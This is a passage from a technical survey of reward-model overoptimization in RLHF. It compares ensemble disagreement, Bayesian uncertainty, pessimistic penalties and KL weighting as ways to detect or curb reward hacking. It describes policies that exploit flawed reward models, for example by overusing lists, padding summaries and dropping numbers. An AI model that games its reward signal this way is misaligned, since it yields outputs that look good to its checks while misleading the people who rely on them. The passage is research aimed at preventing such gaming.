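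Many experiments leave this comparison out, but without it, anything that grows during training will appear to predict the collapse. Suppose, as in the example above, that proxy reward is d and gold reward is d(1 − 0.25d), so the gap between them is 0.25d². Over evenly spaced values of d from 0 to 4, the correlation between d and the gap is 0.97. It is also 0.97 from 0 to 2, where gold reward has not yet fallen. Without a KL penalty, KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d is roughly proportional to the step count. A step counter would therefore pass this test, although it contains no information about any response.

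An uncertainty estimate could still improve on KL distance as a predictor of the fall in gold reward. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, which adds KL distance without affecting quality. A small but well-targeted change can also alter behavior substantially while adding little KL distance. An uncertainty estimate that responded to the second kind of change but not the first would be valuable.

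To test whether uncertainty predicts the fall in gold reward beyond what KL distance predicts, an evaluator can compare responses from the same checkpoint, which all come from a policy at a single KL distance. The evaluator can also use some runs to choose one stopping threshold for uncertainty and another for KL distance, then check which threshold stops new runs at a higher gold reward. A third option is to compare two ranking rules in best-of-n sampling at the same n. If there are no ties, picking the top response moves the policy the same KL distance under either rule, so KL distance cannot explain a difference between them.

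### The adversarial policy optimization experiments

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, tested a warning signal during reinforcement learning. Their uncertainty for a response with last-layer embedding e is

U = b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e)

This is the spread of a Bayesian last layer multiplied by b, with M in place of H. M adds up the products eeᵀ for every chosen and rejected response, plus a small constant on the diagonal, whereas H uses the differences within pairs. (The b here is unrelated to the b in the gold-reward curves.)

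They derive U as a bound on the reward's error, up to a constant, assuming an infinitely wide network. The multiplier b is supposed to reflect the desired confidence level, but that level is hard to choose in advance, so they tune b² over four values instead. The resulting intervals have no stated coverage.

Zhang and colleagues trained gold models with 13 billion parameters and proxies with 7 billion on two datasets, one of conversations with an assistant and one of summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR). They added random errors to 30% of the labels and set the KL penalty to zero to provoke the most severe overoptimization. They recorded the proxy reward, gold reward and uncertainty of the policy's responses every 10 steps during the 1,500 steps of training.

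On both datasets, U generally rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward grew. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, with a similar total size, tracked this gap less well. On the summaries, its disagreement did not rise steadily with the gap, and using five models instead of three did not help. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the smaller models are too weak to capture the preferences.

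The ensemble's failure shows that a measure of uncertainty does not automatically rise during training, so U passed a test that another plausible measure failed. But the samples come from the whole of each run, so anything that grows with training would show a similar pattern if early responses have small gaps and late responses have large ones. The paper does not compare U with KL distance as a predictor.

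Its appendix comes closer to testing whether the warning arrives at the right time. There, Zhang and colleagues try a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that gives a variance for each prediction. On the summaries, its uncertainty climbed sharply between steps 100 and 500, while proxy and gold reward were still close together, but U stayed low. The Gaussian process would have raised a false alarm on that run, although its uncertainty correlated with the gap between the two rewards over the whole run.

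A small ensemble is also poorly suited to flagging individual responses because its variance estimates are noisy. Hahami and colleagues note that the variance computed from five scores has a relative error of about 71%, from the formula √(2/(m − 1)) for m members with Gaussian scores. For three members, the error is 100%. Averaging over thousands of responses removes most of this noise from a training curve, but not from the variance estimate for a single response.

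Zhang and colleagues also used U to change the training itself. Their method, AdvPO, looks for the policy with the best worst-case reward, where the worst case ranges over all final-layer weights within the confidence region. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of some reference responses, such as the preferred answers in the dataset. The worst case then lowers the policy's average advantage over the references by

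b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

AdvPO's penalty is never more than the average of the penalties on each response, because uncertain directions that point opposite ways cancel in the average. AdvPO is therefore less pessimistic than a method that penalizes every response separately.

With AdvPO, gold reward stayed high and U stayed flat. But the policy also stayed at a small KL distance, so the result does not show that U added information beyond KL distance. In a separate experiment with human preference data, GPT-4 and human annotators compared AdvPO with ordinary reinforcement learning that used the same reference responses. AdvPO won 55% of the comparisons and lost 39% on summaries, and won 35.5% and lost 25% on conversations.

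### Newer tests

There is little evidence on models from 2025 and 2026. The Qwen3 experiments of Aouad and colleagues provide gold-reward curves for recent models but do not include an uncertainty estimate. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) correlates ensemble disagreement with the hacking gap over training, separately for each level of conservatism in an earlier training stage. It argues that the policy quickly finds responses that some ensemble members wrongly score highly and others do not. But a simple count of training steps could also correlate with the hacking gap in this way.

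In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) looked at individual responses instead. Their reward model compresses each response into a representation that keeps what predicts the preference labels and discards as much else as possible. They measured how far each response lies from the responses the policy gave before reinforcement learning, using the Mahalanobis distance. This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the original responses varied little. GPT-4 labeled which of the trained policy's responses showed common patterns of reward hacking.

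The trained policy's normal responses stayed close to the original ones, but its hacked responses lay much further out. This held across 15 datasets and four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024. Because the hacked and normal responses came from the same trained policy, its overall KL distance cannot explain the difference between them. The difference is therefore better evidence of a signal that identifies bad responses than any correlation over training time is.

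Miao and colleagues use the distance to calculate the share of responses that would be outliers at the 1% level if the original responses were Gaussian, and they propose stopping training when this share rises. Their results have limited implications for reward-model uncertainty in general because they found the outlier pattern only in their own reward models, not in standard ones. The test also used GPT-4 to detect known kinds of hacking, so it doesn't show whether the distance would reveal a flaw that GPT-4 misses or rewards.

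### How disagreement can miss a collapse

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, by Fariya Afrin and Ibne Farabi Shihab, explains why an ensemble may give no warning at all. It calls each member a judge, whether it is a reward model or a language model that grades responses. Suppose J judges score a response of true quality q, and judge j gives it

r_j = q + c + u_j

Here c is an error that all the judges share and u_j is an error of judge j alone. All the errors average zero over the possible responses and are independent of one another. (Constants that a judge adds to every response to a prompt are left out.)

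The mean score has the error c + ū, where ū is the average of the individual errors. Since independent variances add, and averaging J independent errors divides their variance by J,

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Disagreement is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. Both q and c cancel in r_j minus the mean score, which leaves u_j − ū. The sum of the squares (u_j − ū)² equals the sum of the u_j² minus J·ū², and its expected value is J·Var(u) − Var(u). Dividing by J gives

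expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

So the shared error counts fully toward the risk but does not affect the disagreement. The table compares two panels of five judges. Its lower rows assume that all errors are Gaussian, that true quality is Gaussian with a variance of 1, and that a search picks the one of 100 responses with the highest mean score.

| | Mostly shared error | Only individual error |
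|---|---|---|
| Shared variance | 1 | 0 |
| Individual variance | 0.1 | 1 |
| Variance of the mean's error | 1.02 | 0.2 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| Average overstatement of the selected response | 1.80 | 0.46 |
| Average true quality of the selected response | 1.76 | 2.29 |

The panel with one-tenth the disagreement has about five times the risk, and searching against it ends with a worse response. Adding judges would not fix this, because the variance of the panel's mean error cannot fall below 1.

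If the individual errors are independent Gaussians with equal variances, their average ū is independent of the deviations u_j − ū. Searching for the highest mean score therefore leaves the expected disagreement unchanged, at 0.08 for both a random response and the best of 60,000, while the overstatement keeps growing. Disagreement rises during optimization only if the individual errors are larger for the responses the search selects, as may happen far from the training data. The rising curves of Zhang and colleagues suggest that uncertainty often does grow there, but it need not grow wherever the shared error does.

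### Why the scores alone cannot reveal shared error

One might hope that a cleverer statistic than disagreement would expose the shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can. Take any function h of the prompt and response that averages zero over the possible responses. Now suppose that true quality is really q + h and that every judge's error is smaller by h. Each score becomes

(q + h) + (c − h) + u_j = q + c + u_j

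which is the same as before. Every score is identical in the two cases, and so is anything an evaluator could calculate from the scores. Yet the shared error is c in one case and c − h in the other.

Suppose five judges all rate long answers 3 points above short ones. Long answers may be 3 points better, or they may be no better and the judges may share a bias. Adding a sixth judge with that bias would not help, and neither would collecting a million more scores from the same judges. An evaluator needs either outside evidence of quality or an assumption about the structure of the errors to tell the two cases apart.

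### How much a search can exploit

Afrin and Shihab also bound the damage that a search can do. They assume that the mean's error z has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian variable with variance v. For any positive λ, the expected largest error among n responses is then at most

log(n)/λ + λv/2

They obtain this by replacing the maximum of e^(λz) with the sum over all n responses. The λ that makes the expression smallest is √(2 log(n)/v), which gives

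expected overstatement ≤ √(2v · log n)

plus any constant that the judges add to all responses to the prompt. The expected loss of true quality compared with the best available response is at most twice the square root, because the selected response may have a large positive error while the best one has a large negative error.

For the two panels in the table, with n = 100, the bounds on overstatement are 3.07 and 1.36. The actual averages are 1.80 and 0.46, so the bound ranks the panels correctly but is loose. Computing the bound also requires v, which cannot be estimated from the judges' scores alone because it includes the shared error.

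The bound still holds if the search adapts to earlier scores, but only if the error still averages zero and has equally light tails given the search history. Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that repeated policy training can break this condition by moving the policy towards responses where calibration fails, which is when a developer would most want a guarantee.

### Audits with real judges

In one audit, Afrin and Shihab used up to four reward models from three families to choose the best of 32 responses, and measured quality with a reward model from a fourth family. The responses came from two small language models, with 360 and 500 million parameters. Using four reward models instead of one reduced the average overstatement on a standardized scale from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss of quality compared with the best available response fell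 less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45, respectively.

The four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. Afrin and Shihab calculate this effective number as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), where J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. A value of 1.5 therefore implies a correlation slightly above 0.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found the same problem beyond small reward models, with nine frontier language models from seven families providing only about two independent votes.

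In a second audit, Afrin and Shihab used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so that a program could check the answers exactly. They tested all 31 panels that can be formed from five reward models on the same 32 answers per problem. The full panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and its scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers less. No other way of combining the five scores, including a penalty for disagreement, was reliably better than the plain mean at picking correct answers.

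Even choosing answers by the mean score of all five judges gave a correct answer for only 10% of the test problems, although one was available for about 37%. The language model gets only 3% of its answers right and the test set has 120 problems, so stronger models could give quite different results. The figures show that averaging can help measurably but still miss most of the achievable gain.

### Errors in the gold judge

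When a task has no checkable answers, the outside evidence usually comes from another model, whose own errors distort the measurement. Suppose the gold judge's score is q + η instead of q, where the error η has variance τ² and is independent of the panel's errors. The error of the panel's mean then appears to be c + ū − η. The measured variance of this error is too large by τ², but the panel's disagreement is unchanged because η cancels in the differences between its members' errors.

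Noise in the gold judge looks like additional shared error in the panel, because whenever the gold judge underrates a response, all the other judges seem to overrate it together. With τ² = 1, the panel that has no shared error would show a variance of 1.2 instead of 0.2, while its disagreement stayed at 0.8. An evaluator could easily mistake the gold judge's noise for a serious flaw common to the panel.

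The distortion can also work in the opposite direction and hide a panel's flaw. If the gold judge has the same shared error c as the panel, the subtraction removes it, and the riskier panel in the table would show a variance of 0.02 instead of 1.02. Eisenstein and colleagues added a second judge because of this risk.

Independent noise distorts the gold-reward curves less. η does not affect which responses the search selects, so it averages out over many selected responses and does not create or hide a peak. But it weakens the measured correlation between uncertainty and error for individual responses, and it inflates any estimate of v.

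Afrin and Shihab remove this inflation with a second gold judge. They measure the panel's error once against each gold judge and take the covariance of the two measurements rather than the variance of either. Writing z for the mean's true error and η₁ and η₂ for the errors of the gold judges,

Cov(z − η₁, z − η₂) = Var(z) − Cov(z, η₁) − Cov(z, η₂) + Cov(η₁, η₂)

If the last three terms are zero, the covariance equals the true variance. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625 and a noise variance of 1 for each gold judge, the estimated variance was 1.626 with a single gold judge and 0.623 with the pair.

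The correction therefore assumes that the gold judges' errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the panel's. Two language models trained on similar text are unlikely to meet this assumption. If the gold judges share errors with each other, the estimate is too high, and if they share errors with the panel, it tends to be too low. Afrin and Shihab consider the method most credible when the two gold judges work in different ways, such as a program that checks answers and a learned judge.

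They compared two learned gold judges, built on Llama 3 and Mistral. The rank correlation between the two judges' scores was 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, the measured loss of quality from the panel's choices was 4.0 with one gold judge and 7.3 with the other. A finding that uncertainty predicts lost quality on such prompts could therefore depend on which gold judge the experimenter used.

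The two-judge estimate was also too imprecise to give a useful guaranteed limit on the overstatement in the GSM8K audit. Afrin and Shihab tried to calculate such a limit from 80 pairs of answers. The median estimate of the variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. In all 855 combinations of panel, scoring rule and search size they examined, the guaranteed limit was no tighter than the one already implied by the range of the scores. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

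## Whether penalizing uncertain rewards yields better policies

A developer who can't tell whether uncertainty predicts lost quality can still subtract it from the reward, train a policy and check whether the policy improves. But improvement alone doesn't show that the uncertainty estimate is good, because a penalty can help for other reasons.

### Combining the scores of an ensemble

Let r₁ to r_k be the scores that the k members of an ensemble give to a response. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of turning them into a single reward:

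mean = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

minimum = the lowest of the k scores

penalized mean = mean − λ · variance

The penalty coefficient λ needs a value, whereas the minimum has nothing to tune.

Suppose five reward models give response A the scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and −1, and response B the scores 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.6. A has the higher mean, 2.2 against 1.5, but its variance is 2.56 against 0.004 for B. Choosing by the minimum score selects B (1.4 against −1), and so does subtracting λ = 0.5 times the variance from the mean (1.50 against 0.92). If the score of −1 for A is accurate, B is the better choice. If A is really worth 3, choosing B yields 1.5 points less reward.

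The minimum of the five members' scores is too high only if every member overrates the response. If the members' errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, this would happen for one response in 32. Even then, a search through 12,500 responses would include about 390 that all five members overrate. Shared errors make such responses more common because they push all the scores in the same direction.

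### The guarantee behind pessimism

Pessimistic optimization has a theoretical guarantee that applies to any interval, whatever method produced it. Let the interval for response y run from μ(y) − w(y) to μ(y) + w(y). The developer picks the response ŷ with the highest lower end. Now compare it with any other response y°, such as the best one available. If both intervals contain the true rewards, then

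r*(ŷ) ≥ μ(ŷ) − w(ŷ), because the interval holds at ŷ

≥ μ(y°) − w(y°), because ŷ has the highest lower end

= μ(y°) + w(y°) − 2w(y°)

≥ r*(y°) − 2w(y°), because the interval holds at y°

The regret, the true reward lost by choosing ŷ instead of y°, is therefore at most 2w(y°), the full width of the interval at y°. The same steps work for policies if each term is an average over the policy's responses, and with a KL penalty if both policies' values include it.

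This bound does not depend on the width at ŷ. If a developer maximizes the mean instead, the same reasoning limits regret only to w(y°) + w(ŷ), and an intensive search may well end at a response where w(ŷ) is very large. Pessimism gives a strong guarantee if the reward model's uncertainty is low for good responses, even if it is very high for strange ones.

The derivation uses the lower end of the interval at the optimized response ŷ and the upper end at the reference response y°. A true reward above the interval therefore does no harm at ŷ, and one below it does no harm at y°. Checking how often true rewards fall below the interval for optimized responses, and how often they fall above it for good reference responses, would be more relevant than measuring overall coverage.

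Intervals that are too wide keep the guarantee but make it weaker. Take one response with a mean of 2.0 and a half-width of 0.5, and another with a mean of 1.0 and a half-width of 0.1, and suppose that both means are exactly right. The lower ends are 1.5 and 0.9, so the better response wins. If the widths are four times as large, the lower ends become 0.0 and 0.6, and the worse response wins at a cost of 1.0. The guarantee permits this loss, since the bound has grown from 1.0 to 4.0. Excessive caution thus favours familiar responses over good ones. (A developer who tunes the coefficient can undo a common factor like this one.)

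The guarantee holds even when all the intervals have the same width, in which case the penalty does not change any choice. The guarantee limits how much a pessimistic developer can lose, but it does not imply that the penalty improves the policy, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Ensembles against single reward models

Coste and colleagues optimized a policy with 1.4 billion parameters against ensembles of five reward models. Each reward model predicted 60% to 75% of held-out labels correctly.

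In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final gold reward over the average single model by up to about 30%, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The gains were of this size whether the ensemble used the mean, the minimum or a penalized mean of its members' rewards. Of the three, only the mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy, but the difference in final quality was small. With noisy labels, responses chosen by the mean beat those chosen by single reward models 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the penalized mean, so averaging accounts for nearly all of that gain.

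The penalty mattered more in reinforcement learning. With noisy labels and the smallest reward models (7 million parameters), policies trained on the mean reward won 50.8% of comparisons with policies trained on a single reward model, while those trained on the penalized mean won 59.0%. With the largest reward models (1.3 billion parameters), the figures were 56.2% and 63.1%. These win rates varied by three to four percentage points depending on which single model was used for comparison.

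Coste and colleagues found that neither the minimum nor the penalized mean fully prevented overoptimization in reinforcement learning by itself. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 to either method fully prevented it, with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the resulting policy was significantly worse.

They also tracked ensemble disagreement during training. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized the mean, but only by about 20% when it maximized the penalized mean with λ = 0.1. The policy evidently learned to avoid responses on which the members disagree. That is what the penalty trains it to do, so the result doesn't show that those responses were bad.

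They report in their appendix that the single reward model with the highest validation loss did not suffer from overoptimization, while some with lower losses did. Fit to held-out labels, an intrinsic test, therefore did not predict how well a reward model would withstand optimization.

Coste and colleagues chose the main value of λ, and the KL coefficient for each rule, based on final gold reward. But the choice of λ may not matter much, since most reasonable values worked well in their experiments.

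### Different pretraining seeds

All five members of such an ensemble start from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether this limits their diversity. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per size and task. On ordinary held-out data, the standard deviation of accuracy within each set of 25 was at most 1.2 percentage points.

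Optimization made the differences between reward models clear. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model selected the best of 64 summaries, its selections scored an average of 2.88 under that model, 2.63 under reward models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 under those with different pretraining. Models that share their pretraining therefore share part of the overestimate, and an ensemble of them cannot detect that part.

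The next table gives the share of prompts on which the larger evaluator preferred the selected response to one from the starting policy. All the reward models have 3 billion parameters, and each ensemble has five members. The penalty here is one standard deviation.

| Reward used to select the response | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant conversations, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
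| Same pretraining, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Same pretraining, penalized mean | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| Different pretraining, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining, penalized mean | 89.5% | 79.7% |

Changing the pretraining seeds helped in every comparison. The penalty gave no clear benefit in any of them, though it scored slightly higher for summaries with the smallest models and different pretraining (73.1% against 72.1%). Eisenstein and colleagues fixed the penalty's coefficient at 1, so another value might have done better.

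Results for reinforcement learning were mixed. With the largest reward models, different pretraining seeds and the weakest KL penalty, subtracting the ensemble's standard deviation raised the evaluator's average score for summaries from 2.37 to 2.40, compared with 1.73 for a single reward model. With the smallest reward models and a weak KL penalty, the same subtraction lowered the score for conversations from 1.22 to 0.64, compared with −0.35 for a single model. Most of the improvement over a single model therefore came from using a diverse ensemble rather than from penalizing its disagreement.

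Some errors persisted even when the ensemble members had different pretraining. Policies trained to be helpful came to use lists in about half of their answers, while lists appeared in roughly 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. In the task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so no rule for combining their scores could have prevented them.

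Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic than Coste and colleagues, who had reported that conservative ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n. A difference in setup may explain this. Coste and colleagues labeled their data with the same gold model that later judged the policies, and their proxies' mistakes came partly from random label noise, which affects each ensemble member somewhat differently. By contrast, human preference data can contain a systematic bias that every member learns, such as a slight preference for longer summaries.

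### Later versions of the experiment

A Bayesian reward model can penalize uncertainty without an ensemble. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 70-million-parameter reward model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small additions to the network instead of all its weights. They then extended the Bayesian last-layer method to these additions throughout the network. The resulting model gives each response a mean, which is the ordinary model's score, and a variance.

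Yang and colleagues used these estimates to choose among up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, with the same gold model as Coste and colleagues. When they chose by the ordinary score, gold reward eventually fell as the number of responses grew. Subtracting a multiple of the variance or standard deviation from the score gave considerably better results, and the variance may have worked slightly better. The mean score of an ensemble also clearly beat the single model's score, and penalizing the Bayesian uncertainty of the ensemble's members improved results further.

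Averaging cannot explain the single model's improvement, because the score is the same with and without the penalty. The experiment is therefore more informative about the uncertainty estimate than comparing a penalized ensemble with a single model.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, tried to reduce the compute an ensemble needs. They put three linear heads on one shared network and compared the minimum of the heads' scores with the minimum from three separate reward models. The reward models and the policy had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. Ordinary reinforcement learning overoptimized, while both ensembles resisted overoptimization about equally well. The main comparison does not include the mean of the heads, so it cannot separate the effect of pessimism from that of averaging.

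They also checked calibration and describe the minimum as "technically miscalibrated", which is unsurprising because it is a deliberately low estimate. In this experiment, policies trained on the minimum still did better than those trained on a single score.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) cites a 2025 reward model by Lou and colleagues that represents label noise and epistemic uncertainty separately. The paper reports that this model improved both RewardBench accuracy and the policies trained with it. Because Lou and colleagues changed both the reward model and the use of uncertainty, the better policies could have come from more accurate reward scores rather than from how uncertainty was used.

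### Weighting the KL penalty by variance

Banerjee and Gopalan penalize the policy more heavily for changing the probabilities of uncertain responses, rather than lowering those responses' rewards. Ordinary training subtracts a multiple of log(π/π₀) from each response's reward, where π₀ is the starting policy. Banerjee and Gopalan multiply this term by the response's uncertainty.

A theorem supports a simplified version of the method, in which the policy maximizes estimated reward within a fixed distance of π₀. If the distance gives more weight to responses with high variance, the trained policy is less likely to end up worse than π₀. The proof assumes that the variances are known and that the reward errors are independent and centred on zero, which rules out shared error.

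Their formula for the best policy under the variance-weighted KL penalty is not correct in general. It makes each response's probability proportional to π₀ · exp(R/(κσ²)), where R is the estimated reward, σ² its variance and κ the coefficient. Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt would then change the policy if the variances differ, although such a constant favours no policy over another. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

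log(π/π₀) = (R − ν)/(κσ²) − 1

where ν makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response that is far more uncertain than the others therefore ends up at about 1/e, or 37%, of its original probability, almost regardless of its score. A subtracted penalty, by contrast, can make such a response arbitrarily rare.

Banerjee and Gopalan trained GPT-2 to continue the openings of film reviews with at most ten tokens. They trained 40 policies with the weighted penalty and 40 with the ordinary one, and tuned the coefficient so that both groups ended at the same KL distance. A larger reward model, built on Llama 3, then scored the results.

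| | Average score | Variance across policies |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 0.34 | 0.060 |
| Variance-weighted KL penalty | 0.22 | 0.012 |

The weighted penalty made the results more consistent but removed most of the improvement. Banerjee and Gopalan describe this as trading reward for safety. However, if the scores in each group are roughly normally distributed, about 39% of the policies trained with the weighted penalty would score below the starting policy's average, compared with 27% of those trained with the ordinary penalty. The weighted penalty did worse by the theorem's criterion because its lower variance did not make up for its lower average.

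*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, the 2025 successor, reports better results. It covers seven combinations of policy and reward model, with 80 policies per method in each. Average scores were statistically indistinguishable between methods, but with the weighted penalty the variance across policies was 2.5 to 9 times lower and fewer policies fell below the starting policy. The percentage below it was 5% instead of 29% for GPT-2, and 41% instead of 48% for Mistral-7B with rewards from Gemini 1.5 Flash.

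In six of the seven combinations, a large language model supplied the uncertainty by giving each text a range of scores, such as 40 to 60, to represent how a diverse population might judge it. Training used a random number from that range as the reward, and evaluation used the midpoint as the true score. The stated variance was therefore correct by construction. These runs test what the weighted penalty does with perfect uncertainty estimates, but they don't test whether a reward model can produce such estimates.

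A stronger KL penalty could also explain part of the result. In the algorithm as printed, the ordinary method multiplies log(π/π₀) by 1 and the new method multiplies it by σ². For scores spread evenly between 40 and 60, σ² is 33. Unless another coefficient offsets this difference, the new method holds the policy much closer to its starting point, which by itself would reduce variation between training runs.

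A further experiment made the variances more alike by narrowing the allowed range of scores. The ordinary method's variance across policies was 4.5 times that of the weighted method when scores ranged from 1 to 100, and 1.8 times when they ranged from 1 to 10. A smaller gap is expected, because with equal variances the weighted penalty is just an ordinary KL penalty with a different coefficient.

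### A coefficient derived from the KL penalty

Hahami and colleagues derive all three of Coste and colleagues' rules from one formula. They write β for the coefficient of the KL penalty (called τ earlier) and assume that the reward model gives a distribution p over each response's reward.

Imagine an adversary who can replace p with a less favourable distribution Q but pays β times the KL distance between them. The worst average reward that the adversary can arrange, with this cost included, is

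r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) } = −β · log E_p[e^(−r/β)]

The worst Q is p reweighted in proportion to e^(−r/β), which gives low rewards more weight. Hahami and colleagues propose using r̃ as the training reward; in finance, r̃ is known as the entropic risk measure.

If β is very large, changing p costs too much and r̃ approaches the mean. If β is close to zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, so r̃ approaches the minimum. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ²,

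E_p[e^(−r/β)] = exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²))

and taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the penalized mean with λ = 1/(2β). The developer has already chosen β for the KL penalty, so no free coefficient remains.

The penalized mean can be badly wrong when an ensemble's scores are far from Gaussian. The next table treats response A's five scores (3, 3, 3, 3 and −1) as its full reward distribution.

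| β | Exact r̃ | μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −10.6 |

At β = 0.1, the penalized mean is far below the lowest member score. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' scores could justify such a value.

The result depends partly on using the same β for the policy's KL penalty and the adversary's cost, a choice that does not follow from the uncertainty itself. Hahami and colleagues do this for simplicity and note that the adversary's cost could be any multiple cβ, which would make the coefficient 1/(2cβ).

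The penalty also depends on the choice to include an adversary. Hahami and colleagues also consider a standard Bayesian formulation without one, in which a response with reward r counts as optimal with probability proportional to e^(r/β). Averaging over the uncertain reward then gives β · log E_p[e^(r/β)], which for a Gaussian is μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertain responses receive a bonus instead of a penalty. Even a perfectly calibrated reward distribution is therefore not enough by itself to justify penalizing uncertainty.

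Their paper contains no experiments, but its formula can be compared with the settings in earlier work. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.5 with a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the formula gives λ = 50. The formula could be right and their ensembles could have overstated the reward's standard deviation tenfold, or the ensembles could be accurate and the best policy came from much less caution than the formula implies. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because a tuned λ reflects both the degree of caution and the scale of the uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues point to this problem when they remark that a free coefficient may absorb miscalibration.

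Penalizing variance with a fixed coefficient requires precise variance estimates, which small ensembles do not provide. A variance estimated from five Gaussian scores has a relative error of about 71%, and for about 9% of responses the estimate would be less than a quarter of the true variance. Among 12,500 candidates, more than 1,100 would therefore receive far too small a penalty, and a search for the highest penalized score will favour them.

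### What a gain proves

A penalized ensemble can beat a single reward model for at least three reasons. Averaging five scores removes part of each member's error. The penalty can also regularize the policy, much as a stronger KL penalty or earlier stopping would. Finally, the uncertainty may be higher for responses the reward model overrates. Only the last reason supports the uncertainty estimate, so an experiment has to rule out the others.

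Comparing the penalized mean with the plain mean of the same ensemble rules out averaging as the cause of any improvement. The plain mean also serves as the baseline for a constant penalty, because subtracting the same amount from every reward does not change which policy is best. For a variance-weighted KL penalty, the equivalent baseline is ordinary training with a suitable KL coefficient.

It is harder to rule out that an uncertainty penalty helps only by regularizing the policy. In reinforcement learning, experimenters can test this by comparing the gold reward of policies trained with and without the penalty, at the same KL distance from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty did not change the gold reward at a given distance, so an uncertainty penalty that only restrains the policy should not change it either. One that steers the policy away from overrated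 responses should raise it.

Using the same n in best-of-n sampling matches the KL distance, but not how strongly the proxy reward is optimized. Adding random noise to the scores weakens the search, somewhat like reducing n. If n is already past the point where gold reward peaks, the noise could therefore raise gold reward even though it contains no information.

A shuffled penalty would test for this. The experimenter gives each response the penalty of another randomly chosen response to the same prompt, so the penalties keep their sizes but lose their connection to the responses. If the real penalty produces higher gold reward than the shuffled one, the benefit depends on which responses it penalizes. That still would not prove that the penalty measures epistemic uncertainty. For example, disagreement might simply increase with length, in which case a penalty on length could work equally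 well without the extra computation.

| Study | Comparison without the uncertainty penalty | Shuffled penalty | Treatment of KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Ensemble mean | No | Same n, or gold reward plotted against KL distance |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Ensemble mean | No | Same n, or gold reward plotted against KL distance |
| Yang and colleagues | Same single model, and ensemble mean | No | Same n |
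| Ahmed and colleagues | Single model | No | Gold reward plotted against KL distance |
| Banerjee and Gopalan | Ordinary KL penalty | No | Coefficient tuned to equalize it |
| *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* | Ordinary KL penalty | No | No matching in the printed algorithm |

Comparing the peaks of the gold-reward curves can partly substitute for testing a shuffled penalty. A penalty that only weakens the search can at best return a policy to roughly the peak of its original curve. If optimizing the penalized score reaches a higher gold reward than optimizing the unpenalized score does at any n, or at any point in training, the penalty must be doing more than weakening the search.

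By this standard, averaging produced the clearest gain. Without label noise, Coste and colleagues saw hardly any overoptimization in best-of-n, even with single reward models, so weaker search cannot explain why ensembles improved results there by up to 30%. But the plain mean achieved that improvement too. The evidence for the penalty comes mainly from Coste and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs and Yang and colleagues' single Bayesian model. However, the plain mean did better than the penalty in Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n results with large reward models, and accounting for uncertainty lowered the average score in Banerjee and Gopalan's runs at equal KL distance.

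## Whether uncertainty picks better preference queries

While a penalty keeps the policy away from responses with uncertain reward estimates, preference querying sends such responses to a rater, because a label should improve the reward model most where it has learned least. To test this, experimenters collect the same number of labels for pairs chosen by an uncertainty-based acquisition rule and for random pairs, then compare the resulting reward models or policies.

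### Choosing by variance

Suppose that each of M heads scores two responses, y and y′. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores of head m into a probability that a rater would prefer y:

p_m = σ(r_m(y) − r_m(y′))

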